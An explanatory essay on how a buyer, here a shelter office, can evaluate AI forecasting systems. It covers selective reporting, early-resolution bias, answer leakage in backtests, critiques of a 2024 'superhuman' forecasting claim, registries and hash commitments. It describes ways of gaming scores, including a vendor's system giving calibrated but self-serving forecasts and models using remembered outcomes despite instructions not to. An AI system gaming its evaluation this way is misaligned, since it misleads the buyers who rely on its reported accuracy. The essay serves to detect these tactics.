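Offering forecasters a contract designed to scare off impostors runs into the same difficulty as grading their forecasts. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026), which follows earlier work by Olszewski and Sandroni, shows that if experts can't gather new information, charlatans would all accept any contract that every expert would accept. This is because, whatever a charlatan believes about the outcome, some expert could believe nearly the same, and the contract would then be worth nearly the same to both.

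Adding a second expert also helps. Barreras and Riascos pay each expert according to how far its Brier score beats the other's, plus a small bonus. An informed expert can't expect to lose money, so it accepts these terms. A very cautious ignorant expert refuses because the other expert might be informed. But a less cautious one may accept anyway, and two ignorant experts with identical forecasts always collect the bonus. AI vendors that build on the same general model could produce nearly identical forecasts.

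Whitmeyer and Zhang's own solution defines expertise differently, as the ability to find things out, which fits AI forecasters rather well. Suppose the chance of a bed shortage is either 75% or 25%, and a $50 study identifies the right figure three times in four. The contract pays the expert $450. In return, the expert names the outcome it considers less likely, shortage or no shortage, and pays a $1,000 penalty if that outcome occurs.

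A charlatan who thinks a shortage is 50% likely expects to pay the penalty half the time and lose $50, so it declines the contract. An expert who starts with the same belief can run the study, which cuts the chance of the penalty to 3/8. The expert accepts because it expects to gain $25, which is the $450 payment minus $375 in expected penalties and $50 for the study. But a charlatan who is convinced, for no good reason, that a shortage is 60% likely expects to gain $50 and also accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to all experts is also acceptable to charlatans with certain beliefs, and their own contract deters only charlatans who recognize how little they know.

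### What the shelter office should ask for

The theorems of Foster and Vohra and of Sandroni apply to tests that pass or fail a single forecaster when any world is possible. They don't show that an ignorant forecaster can match an informed rival's Brier score. On average, the rival's score is better by the squared distance between the ignorant forecast and the true chance, and randomizing the forecasts doesn't remove that gap. The ignorant forecaster can close it only by getting close to the true chance or by copying someone who has.

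So the office should ask for a comparison with informed rivals on the same questions, with every forecast sealed until all have been submitted. It should ask how far the forecaster outperformed those rivals instead of whether it passed.

This protects the office against knowledgeable vendors as well as ignorant ones. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies experts who know the true probabilities but whose profit depends on what the customer does. Suppose the vendor earns a commission on leases, and knows that half of all winters have a 40% chance of a shortage and the other half a 2% chance. The office leases whenever the forecast is above 20%. If the vendor says 21% every year, it is perfectly calibrated and the office leases every time. Its Brier score would be about 0.166, the same as for forecasting the base rate every year, while an honest rival with the same knowledge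 would score about 0.130.

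## Which forecasts are counted

Suppose a forecaster says 70% on each of 100 toss-ups, and 50 of the events happen. Its Brier score is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. It then publishes, unaltered, all 50 hits but only 21 of the 50 misses. Of the 71 published events, 70.4% happened, so the forecaster looks calibrated, and its Brier score on them is 0.208.

A comparison with the base rate would expose this record, because giving all 71 events a 70.4% chance also scores 0.208. But the forecaster can easily get around this check by taking 200 toss-ups, saying 70% on half of them and 30% on the other half, and again leaving out 29 of every 50 forecasts that turned out wrong. The published record now has 142 events, of which exactly half happened. The base rate scores 0.25 and the forecaster scores 0.208, so the forecaster appears to be able to tell likely events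 from unlikely ones.

The shelter office can't detect the 58 missing forecasts by any calculation on those 142. It has to ask how many forecasts the system made in the period, and whether each got a serial number at the time, so that gaps would show. The serial numbers are stronger evidence if an outsider holds the list.

### Questions that resolve early

A vendor can also produce a misleading record without hiding anything, by scoring each question as soon as it resolves. Suppose 100 questions of the form "Will X happen by the end of 2030?" are asked at the start of 2026, and each event has a 30% chance of happening, spread evenly over the five years. After one year, about six events have happened and the other 94 questions are still open, so every resolved question is a yes. On those questions, a forecaster who gave every event 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01, while one who correctly said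 30% gets 0.49, where lower is better.

The reckless forecaster keeps this lead for five years, until the deadline passes and about 70 questions resolve as no. The scores then become 0.57 for the reckless forecaster and 0.21 for the honest one.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, looked for this effect in 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus. Only 35, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, had deadlines still in the future. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events at a given forecast probability by about 1.5 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record. The share of questions that resolve early can be larger elsewhere. Paleka and colleagues found that it was at least 10% in one test set for AI forecasters, and it could easily be higher for a young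 company with many long-range questions.

The bias is reversed when a question can resolve early only as no. "Will the mayor serve until the end of 2030?" can resolve as no next month but can't resolve as yes before the deadline, so early scoring makes forecasters who gave low probabilities look better than they are.

The remedy is to score only questions whose closing date has passed, and to leave out the rest even if their answers are known. The vendor can do this by grouping questions that opened in the same period with the same deadline, and reporting how many in each group resolved yes, resolved no or remain open. Waiting for the closing dates can take a long time. Lehmann gives the example of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where the survey had forecast less than a 10% chance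 of one above 6.7, but nobody can properly score the full set of forecasts until 2038.

Lehmann prefers forecasts that are broken down by date. In the example with 100 questions, the honest forecaster would give each event a 6% chance of happening in 2026, and the reckless one would give it 18%. All 100 of these one-year questions resolve at the end of the year, with scores of 0.056 for the honest forecaster and 0.071 for the reckless one. The honest forecaster is ahead after one year instead of five.

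### How early answers tempt forecasters

Forecasters notice when a question could resolve as yes soon but as no only years later. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on a question about antitrust lawsuits, on the platform Foretell, that probably couldn't resolve as no for five years. He wrote that by then "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". If someone believes an event has a 30% chance, but cares one and a half times as much about points from an early yes as about points from a no in 2030, they do best under the Brier score by saying 39%.

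Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, found a pattern like this on Metaculus. When forecasters gave a 25% chance to events with a fixed date, such as election results, 23.2% of those events happened. When they gave 25% to events that could happen at any time before a deadline, only 17.1% did. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each person's forecasts of the two kinds. Impatience would explain the gap, but people may instead overrate the chance that something dramatic will happen before a deadline.

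Some platforms have made the temptation worse. Sempere and Lawsen showed in 2021 that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged scores over the days a question was actually open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and can't happen after that, but the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who reports r for the two weeks, and 0% afterwards, expects

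0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²

which is lowest at r = 74%. The forecaster believes 10%, but gets the best expected score by saying 74%.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a fix called score truncation. The site averages over a question's full scheduled life and counts each day after an early resolution as zero. The two weeks then have a weight of 2/52 whether or not the question resolves early, so the best report is 10% again. But truncation doesn't remove the effect of impatience, because forecasters still get the points for an early yes sooner.

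### Easy questions and skipped ones

A forecaster can get a better average score by avoiding uncertain questions, even when it knows the exact odds. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) can expect to improve it only on questions with a true chance below p or above 1 − p. For an average of 0.16, those limits are 20% and 80%. Even a perfect forecaster would expect to score 0.21 on the shelter question, at 30%, so a vendor protecting its 0.16 average would decline to answer it. Any forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen that average whatever the outcome.

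Comparing the forecaster with a crowd on the same questions only partly corrects for which questions are counted. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecaster can beat the crowd's Brier score by at most 0.0025, even with a forecast of 0%. If the forecaster's average lead over the crowd is 0.02, counting that question lowers the average, even though the forecaster did better than the crowd on it.

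Platforms deal with missing forecasts in different ways:

- The Good Judgment Project, whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, gave people who skipped a question the median score of their group. They could still gain by skipping questions on which they expected to do worse than the median.
- In its tournaments, Metaculus adds up peer scores and counts zero, the average participant's score, for a skipped question. This rewards people for answering everything on which they expect to beat the average.

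Total scores also have a weakness, because they reward forecasters for answering more questions. Someone can collect points just by copying the crowd on every question. Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of the top ten forecasters under the points system Metaculus used until late 2023 had done worse per question than the crowd.

The office can avoid most of this by choosing the questions itself and filling in the base rate wherever the vendor gives no answer. A skipped question is then scored as if the vendor had forecast the base rate. Skipping can be legitimate, and a forecaster that abstains when it can't improve on the base rate is useful. But the office needs to see how many questions the vendor declined, and which ones, next to its score on the rest.

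A vendor can be just as selective about which contests it reports. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* gives its author's own rankings on Good Judgment Open, which ranged from the top 0.1% on one set of questions to about the 60th percentile on another. Quoting only the first would be truthful but would leave out the weaker result. A buyer should therefore ask for the results of every contest the system entered, including those it left early.

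### Late forecasts and last updates

Forecasting gets easier as the date approaches. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* points out that predicting an industry's annual sales to within 1% is a better forecast a year ahead than five days ahead. If no night has gone over 1,200 people by mid-February, almost anyone could put the chance of a shortage this winter at 3%. If the count then stays low, that forecast scores 0.0009, a hundred times better than the 0.09 for saying 30% in September. But it comes too late to be of use to the office, which had to decide about the lease in September.

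Counting only the last update can also inflate a forecaster's score. Metaculus gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves yes. The forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then gives 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. On a scale where 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100, the daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68. Metaculus averages these to 27, while a vendor that counted only the final forecast would report 68.

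Averaging over time mixes forecasts made at very different horizons. Metaculus also calculates a *spot score*, which uses only the forecast that stood at one moment, normally when the site reveals the crowd's forecast. That is closer to what the office needs, so the office should ask for the forecast that stood in mid-September before each past winter, and for scores broken down by horizon on other questions. The vendor should also say whether it counts each update as a separate forecast, because a system that updates every day could turn one winter's question into more than 150 entries.

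### Vague wording

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) describes a hypothetical financial pundit who keeps warning that something bad is brewing in the markets but says nobody can know when. After every fall in prices, the pundit claims to have predicted it. The warning has no deadline or threshold, so it can never be wrong.

Interpreting vague forecasts generously can improve a track record as much as deleting misses. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to 100 loosely worded events. Fifty clearly happen, 30 clearly don't, and 20 are arguable, such as "serious pressure on the shelter system" in a winter when the count peaked at 1,150. Counting all 20 as hits makes the forecaster perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, while counting them all as misses gives a score of 0.29. A vendor could choose the favorable interpretation each time without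 thinking of it as cheating.

An AI forecaster that writes several pages of reasons for each number gives its vendor many sentences to quote afterwards. The office should score only the number, using wording and a resolution rule that the vendor can show it fixed beforehand. For arguable cases, the office should ask who decided the outcome and whether that person had seen the forecast. It can then have someone who hasn't seen the forecast decide those cases again. If the score gets much worse, the original score depended on generous readings.

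### Old versions and hidden funds

AI companies replace their models often, and a vendor can drop a weak version's record on the grounds that it no longer sells that version. This is partly reasonable, because the old version's mistakes may be poor evidence of how well the new one forecasts. But dropping weak records can also make the remaining version look better than it is, because the top scorer among a dozen equally good versions leads by luck.

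Mutual fund companies have started several funds privately, a practice called incubation, and later opened only some of them to the public. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% a year after adjusting for risk, but that the advantage disappeared once the public could invest. According to Darden School of Business' *Watch out for fairy tale returns*, fund managers incubated almost a quarter of new funds between 1996 and 2005. One firm incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its overall performance after it opened to the public was mediocre.

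Fund companies have other motives besides choosing lucky winners. Shirley and Stark (2016) found in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?* that companies also open many funds that did badly in incubation, often in categories that attract a lot of money. Even so, the average incubated fund had a flattering history.

A forecaster can also open many accounts, give each different forecasts, and show only the one with the best record. Sempere and Lawsen describe another use of extra accounts, which is to make bad forecasts on the same questions so that the owner's main account looks better by comparison. A buyer should ask for a list of every version and account the company has run, including any it never announced, with start and end dates and full results.

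Hedge funds show how large the effect can be across an industry. They report to commercial databases voluntarily, mostly as marketing, and a fund that joins after a few good years can add its earlier returns. Researchers call this *backfill*. *The Fix is In* (Jorion and Schwarz, 2017) found that about 40% of the returns in two large databases were backfilled. In one of them, TASS, the average return was 10.16% a year with backfilled returns and 5.66% without them.

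Many researchers had tried to correct for this by cutting the first year or two from every fund's history. In TASS, cutting two years lowers the average only to 8.82%. About a tenth of funds had backfilled more than six years, so most of the flattering returns remained. Jorion and Schwarz instead recommend dropping all returns from before a fund joined the database. They also found that funds with better backfilled returns tended to charge higher fees, although higher fees didn't predict better returns after listing.

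For an AI forecaster, the equivalent of the listing date is the day the vendor committed to publishing all of that version's results. Forecasts from before that day shouldn't count, even if the vendor really made them at the time. This excludes some honest evidence, but the office can't tell it from dishonest evidence.

People who compile records can also introduce survivorship bias by accident. Aggarwal and Jorion (2010), in *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns*, traced one case to a merger between the hedge fund database TASS and another database. About 60% of the funds TASS added between April 1999 and November 2001 had probably come from a list of funds that were still operating, which inflated their average returns by more than 5% a year.

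A buyer's own memory works like that list. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* describes an attempt to study the methods of successful futurists, starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. Every futurist on it with predictions old enough to check had a poor record. The author had to pick people with good records from memory for comparison, and warns that this could bias the results. If the shelter office asks around for AI forecasters that have done well, it will mostly hear about those that were good or lucky. It would do better to start from a list of every system that entered some contest two years ago and find out what happened to each one.

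## Tests on events that have already happened

The shelter office wants to know what the vendor's system would have forecast in mid-September before each of the last ten winters. The system didn't exist for most of them, so the vendor offers a *backtest*, in which it runs today's system on questions about past winters and tries to limit it to information from before each September. Developers like backtests because they give a score within hours, while a live test of this winter's forecast can't finish before March.

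The answers already exist, so information about them can reach the system in several ways. Researchers call this *leakage*. A system that has seen the answers will look like a good forecaster.

### How the answers get in

Sometimes a question's presence in the test reveals its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which she would have done in 2026. A system tested on it in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes yet. Any question that resolves before its closing date can reveal its answer this way. Such questions made up at least 3.8% of one published test set and at least 10% of another. Getting all of them right would improve a Brier score of 0.18 (lower is better) by about 0.007 on the first set and 0.018 on the second. As with live records, the remedy is to leave out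 questions whose closing date hasn't passed.

Web searches are a bigger problem. Developers usually use a search engine's date filter to hide pages from after the cutoff date, but websites often update a page without changing its date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, the filter let through a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article shown beside a link to news of a launch in December 2023. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff, and for 41%, a page gave the answer outright.

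Search results can leak information about later events even when the pages are old and unchanged, because today's search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it only became world-famous with the pandemic.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results while questions were still open, then repeated the searches after the outcomes were known to measure how later searching affects scores. An AI model scored 0.224 on 60 questions with the saved results, where lower is better. With the later results, filtered by date, it scored between 0.080 and 0.194, depending on the search service. The market price scored 0.176 on the full set of questions, so a score as low as 0.080 is reason to suspect that the filter let through information about the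 outcomes.

A model can also remember the answer from its training. Developers publish a cutoff date for training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that it is only a guideline. They recommend counting only events after the model's release, or at least leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff. This leaves few questions for testing the newest models, and most of those test only short-range forecasts.

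Telling a model to ignore what it knows about past events doesn't fully stop it from using that knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did better on questions from before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of the gap. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data included that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended that September, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model to have seen the answers, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

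The shelter staff couldn't detect this by reading the system's explanations. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of explanations mentioned nothing from after the date in the instruction, yet these models had a larger gap than the others.

Finally, some developers have an AI model write questions from later news articles. News reports mostly cover things that happened, often including details nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One test set included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from that test set and gave it no news. It got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%.

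Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that fixing these problems would lower the published scores. Someone has to measure the leakage to find that out.

### How much leakage is worth

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can suggest leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061. A model legitimately knows more about the period around its cutoff, and that knowledge becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone can't distinguish this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

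They offer two ways to measure leakage with outside information:

- Look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorized outcomes stop abruptly.
- Find a similar model that can't have seen the outcomes, and subtract its change in score over the same period from the change in the tested model's score.

A test of these methods used two copies of a model. Both were trained on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes. With one document per question, the first copy's Brier score was about 0.01 better than the second's, and with 64 it was 0.063 better. The effect was largest on the hardest questions.

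A partial memory is enough to do most of the damage. If an honest forecast would have an error of e, and leaked information moves it a fraction w of the way to the right answer, the Brier score improves by

e² − ((1 − w)e)² = e² × w(2 − w)

Suppose an event happens and the honest forecast was 40%, which scores 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, it becomes 70% and scores 0.09. Moving halfway produces 75% of the possible improvement in the score.

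Zhang and Stadie found clear leakage in one commercial model, GPT-5.5. Its error jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, compared with forecasts that related models had made live. In five other models, the apparent leakage was no longer significant after comparison with a clean model, but these tests could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

Correcting a backtest means adding the estimated leakage to the Brier score. In the experiment with planted documents, leakage averaged 0.024 per question, which would turn a score of 0.110 into 0.134. Zhang and Stadie don't give a corrected overall score for GPT-5.5, because the jump measures leakage only near the cutoff.

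### The superhuman claim of 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine, built on GPT-4o. Phan, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024) that the bot was 87.7% accurate on 177 past events from Metaculus, compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd. They reasoned that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches one is too. To keep the bot from seeing the outcomes, they relied on a training cutoff of October 2023 and limited it to articles published before a certain date.

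Critics soon found problems with both safeguards. One test question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. In the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, a reader described searching Google for that topic with a date limit of October 1, 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 19, 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code did check when pages had last changed, but doubted that the check was reliable.

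Danny Halawi, who had also built an AI forecaster, pointed out that GPT-4o could name the person who became Speaker of the House at the end of October 2023, which was one of the Metaculus questions. He also ran the bot's code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195, far worse than the crowd's 0.141.

FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* added that the bot beat the crowd only after its forecasts received a statistical adjustment that the crowd's didn't. FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, disclosed that a simple bot with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete.

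The gap of 0.054 over 324 questions in Halawi's test is unlikely to be luck, although he published the result as a social media thread and some readers wanted a second replication. The test was a backtest with the same search code, so any leaks through search would probably have helped the bot.

### A more careful backtest

A year later, the investment firm Bridgewater made a similar claim with much better evidence. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system in which several AI agents research a question separately, another agent investigates their disagreements, and a formula then moves the forecast away from 50%. On ForecastBench questions from 2024, the system scored 0.1076, which was better than the superforecasters' 0.1110. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so they claimed parity. The system still scored better when they applied the same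 formula to the superforecasters' forecasts.

Alur and colleagues also looked for leakage. An AI judge flagged suspicious search results, and people checked 502 results by hand. From this, the researchers estimated that about 1.65% of all results leaked. As a worst case, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags. The Brier score, measured without the system's last steps, rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

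This is reassuring, but it isn't really the worst case. The judge missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found. Questions with one to four flags also kept their original scores, although a single page can reveal the answer. Even a small share of leaking results can affect many questions. If a system reads 50 results per question and each has an independent 1.65% chance of leaking the answer, 56% of questions will have at least one leak. Real leaks probably cluster on fewer questions, but the office would need to know the share of questions affected rather than the share of results.

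Alur and colleagues also ran a live test in August 2025, which rules out leakage. On the 64 prediction markets that closed within days, their system scored 0.1002 without seeing the prices, and the market scored 0.1111. That is too few questions to tell the two apart, because with a σ of 0.15 (the typical spread of the score differences), a test of 64 questions can reliably detect only a true lead of about 0.05 or more. The live test also included no superforecasters, so it is better evidence that the system is generally competent than that it matches superforecasters.

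In live results from 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters. But most of those systems are newer than the ones in the 2025 backtest, so their results can't show that the backtest was free of leaks.

### What backtests are good for

Backtests are most useful to developers, who may change a system every week and can't wait months to learn whether each change helped. If two versions use the same model and read the same saved pages, leakage will often help both about equally, so the difference between their scores can still be informative. The comparison is less reliable when the versions differ in what they remember or how well they search, because one may score higher by finding more leaks.

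Saving the evidence in advance solves much of the problem. For ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues searched for evidence on 150 open questions every two days, starting in September 2026, and recorded what four search services returned. Developers can replay those results to any model released before then, as often as they like. Changing the search service altered one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models tested. A live contest in which each system does its own searching couldn't have separated the effect of the search service from the effect of the model.

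Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a fixed date, so it can't remember later events. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a series of such models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The newest model made up an answer when asked about Claude Code, which was released in 2025. These models are especially useful in finance because, as *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) explains, price data are usually too limited to set aside a recent period for testing.

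*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its own models of this kind as a conservative lower bound on how much someone could have predicted without leakage from training. But the DatedGPT models have only 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than leading commercial models, so their scores are weak evidence about the system a vendor is selling.

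### What a backtest must disclose

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found substantial gaps in disclosure, such as missing descriptions of the programs built around the AI models. The shelter office should give a backtest no weight unless the vendor provides:

- every question, with the date someone wrote it, the date it resolved, and the rule for including it
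- the release date and training cutoff of every AI model in the system, with separate scores for questions that resolved after the latest release
- the pages the system read for each question, and whether anyone saved them before the outcome
- the share of questions with a leak, who checked, and the score without those questions
- the number of versions the vendor tried on the same questions before choosing this one
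- the same version's score on live forecasts, however few there are

The vendor will struggle with the second item. If its system uses a model released in spring 2026, all ten past winters came before the release, and the model's training data may include reports on any of them.

A bad result is easier to trust than a good one, because leakage usually improves the score. In a backtest on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126, against 0.111 for the market price (lower is better), and leakage is unlikely to explain why it did worse. Likewise, if the vendor's system can't beat the office's own spreadsheet on past winters, even though it may have had access to the answers, the office can reject it without waiting for a live test.

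## Registries and outside scorers

A live forecast can't contain leaked answers if the forecaster made it before the event. But the shelter office has only the vendor's word that the forecasts were made in time and that no bad ones are missing. A *registry* is a dated record of forecasts kept by a third party, so that nobody has to rely on the vendor's word.

### How a sound registry works

Imagine that a university department runs a registry and includes the shelter question among 200 others this autumn.

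1. The department writes each question and names the source that will settle it, here the city's published nightly counts, with a second source in case the city stops publishing. It also fixes the scoring rule and the baseline.
2. The vendor registers one exact version of its system. The entry lists the AI models inside it, their instructions and search tools, and how many runs the system averages for each forecast.
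3. Every system forecasts every question by the same deadline. The department numbers and dates each forecast as it arrives and keeps it sealed.
4. After the deadline, the department opens every forecast. A missing one gets a score that the rules set beforehand.
5. On March 1, someone who hasn't seen the forecasts reads the counts and records the outcome.
6. The department publishes the questions, forecasts, outcomes and scores, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

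The last step is useful even when the registry is honest. Dominus used public data to work out why the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench had fallen. In the comments on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a reader recalculated the Metaculus crowd's Brier score using forecasts from the whole life of each question and got 0.126. The site's default view gave a better score because it counted only the forecasts standing at resolution.

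### Sealing a forecast

A forecaster may not want to publish a forecast immediately, because rivals could copy it. It can instead publish a *hash*, a short string of characters that a public formula produces from any text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing "30%" to "31%" gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. If the forecaster publishes the hash in September and the text in March, anyone can run the formula on the text and check that the result matches the hash.

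The text also needs a long random string after the forecast. Otherwise a rival could run the formula on "Question 17: 0%", "Question 17: 1%" and so on, and find the vendor's forecast in at most 101 tries. The vendor reveals the random string with the forecast. Cryptographers call this procedure a *commitment*.

A hash doesn't show when it was made, so an outsider has to record when it appeared. The registry can do this, or the vendor can use a service such as OpenTimestamps, which ties hashes to the Bitcoin blockchain. The blockchain is a public ledger that is extremely hard to rewrite.

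A commitment proves that the forecaster had written this forecast by that date, but not that it was the only one. A vendor could seal both 0% and 100% for every question and later open whichever turned out right. Each opened forecast would be genuine and have a perfect Brier score of 0. The vendor could also seal whole lists of answers, as in the stock-tip fraud. Ten yes-or-no questions have only 1,024 possible lists of answers, so sealing them all guarantees a perfect one, and a computer can produce that many hashes in well under a second.

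The registry therefore has to number the entries, accept only one per system for each question, and score a hidden forecast worse than a revealed one. If a vendor seals forecasts of 30% and 70% on the same question and reveals only the better one, it scores 0.09. If it has to reveal both, it averages 0.29. If the registry gives every unopened entry the worst possible score of 1, a vendor that hides one averages 0.545, so it does better to reveal both. A vendor can still enter under several names, so the registry also has to check who owns each entry.

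### What registration did for medical trials

Medical researchers have much more experience with registries than forecasters do. Before a trial, they are supposed to register its *primary outcome*, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

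The likely reason is that researchers used to measure many things and then present the most favorable one as the main result. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a primary outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their primary outcome, so nearly half might have reported a success if their researchers had been free to choose the main result afterward.

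But none of the earlier trials had registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo had hardly changed (60% and 64%), so tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation. They couldn't rule out that routine care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and they don't claim that registration caused the drop. In their list, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so many must have registered partway through, which is another reason for caution. Very large trials also often find no benefit. Only 33 of the 120 in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome.

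A fairer test compares registered and unregistered trials of the same treatment. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues made this comparison in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (2016). They found effects about 19% larger in trials that hadn't been registered beforehand, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Registration probably reduces exaggeration, but by far less than the fall from 57% to 8% suggests.

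Many researchers don't stick to what they registered. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, found that 130 of 389 registered trials had changed a primary outcome by the time of publication. Those trials reported effects 16% larger on average. Of the 559 published trials they checked against the registries, 92 were registered only after they had ended. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, still found outcome discrepancies in about a third of trials.

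Anyone can compare a published trial with its registry entry, but the work is slow and journals don't always publish the problems it finds. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. They found undeclared changes or omissions in 58 of the 67 trials and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, and two journals published none.

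Vague registrations also achieve little. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur and Cook studied 15,992 test results from economics experiments. Registration alone did not meaningfully reduce signs that researchers had massaged their results, but studies that had also registered a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer. In the published version, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) add that many registrations have no such plan or too little detail to constrain anyone.

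A forecast of a bed count leaves less room for reinterpretation than a medical trial does. But a vendor could still register 200 forecasts and then advertise its score on the 40 about economics, where it happened to do well. So the registry should decide in advance which score is the main one, and someone has to compare the vendor's advertising with that score.

### Testing centers that run the forecaster themselves

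Seismologists have gone further than medical researchers. In the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which began in California in 2007, the testers run many of the forecasting models themselves.

*The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's rules for testing earthquake forecasts. Before an experiment starts, the participants agree on the region, the range of magnitudes, the scoring methods and the official earthquake catalog that will settle the results. Modelers must specify their forecasts with "zero degrees of freedom", and nobody may reinterpret the observations afterwards. If a model updates its forecasts as new earthquakes happen, the modelers hand over the source code. The testing center installs it and generates the forecasts automatically, so the modelers can't improve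 the model partway through or withhold forecasts from a day when it did badly.

Between 2007 and 2018, CSEP ran 27 models for California this way. According to *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, they produced 51,625 next-day forecasts, which the researchers scored against 597 earthquakes. About 95% of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, but only two-thirds were consistent with where they occurred. The forecasts and the scoring software are public, as Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) explain in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*. Anyone who later invents a better test can apply it to the original forecasts.

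One CSEP experiment shows why seismologists insist on live tests. Rhoades and colleagues had combined existing California models into 16 hybrids, tuning them on earthquakes from 2006 to 2010. On those earthquakes, five hybrids were significantly better than the best single model, even after a penalty for the tuning. Bayona, Savran and colleagues then scored all 16 on the 40 earthquakes of the next ten years and found that none was significantly better (*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, 2022), though 40 earthquakes are too few to rule out a small advantage.

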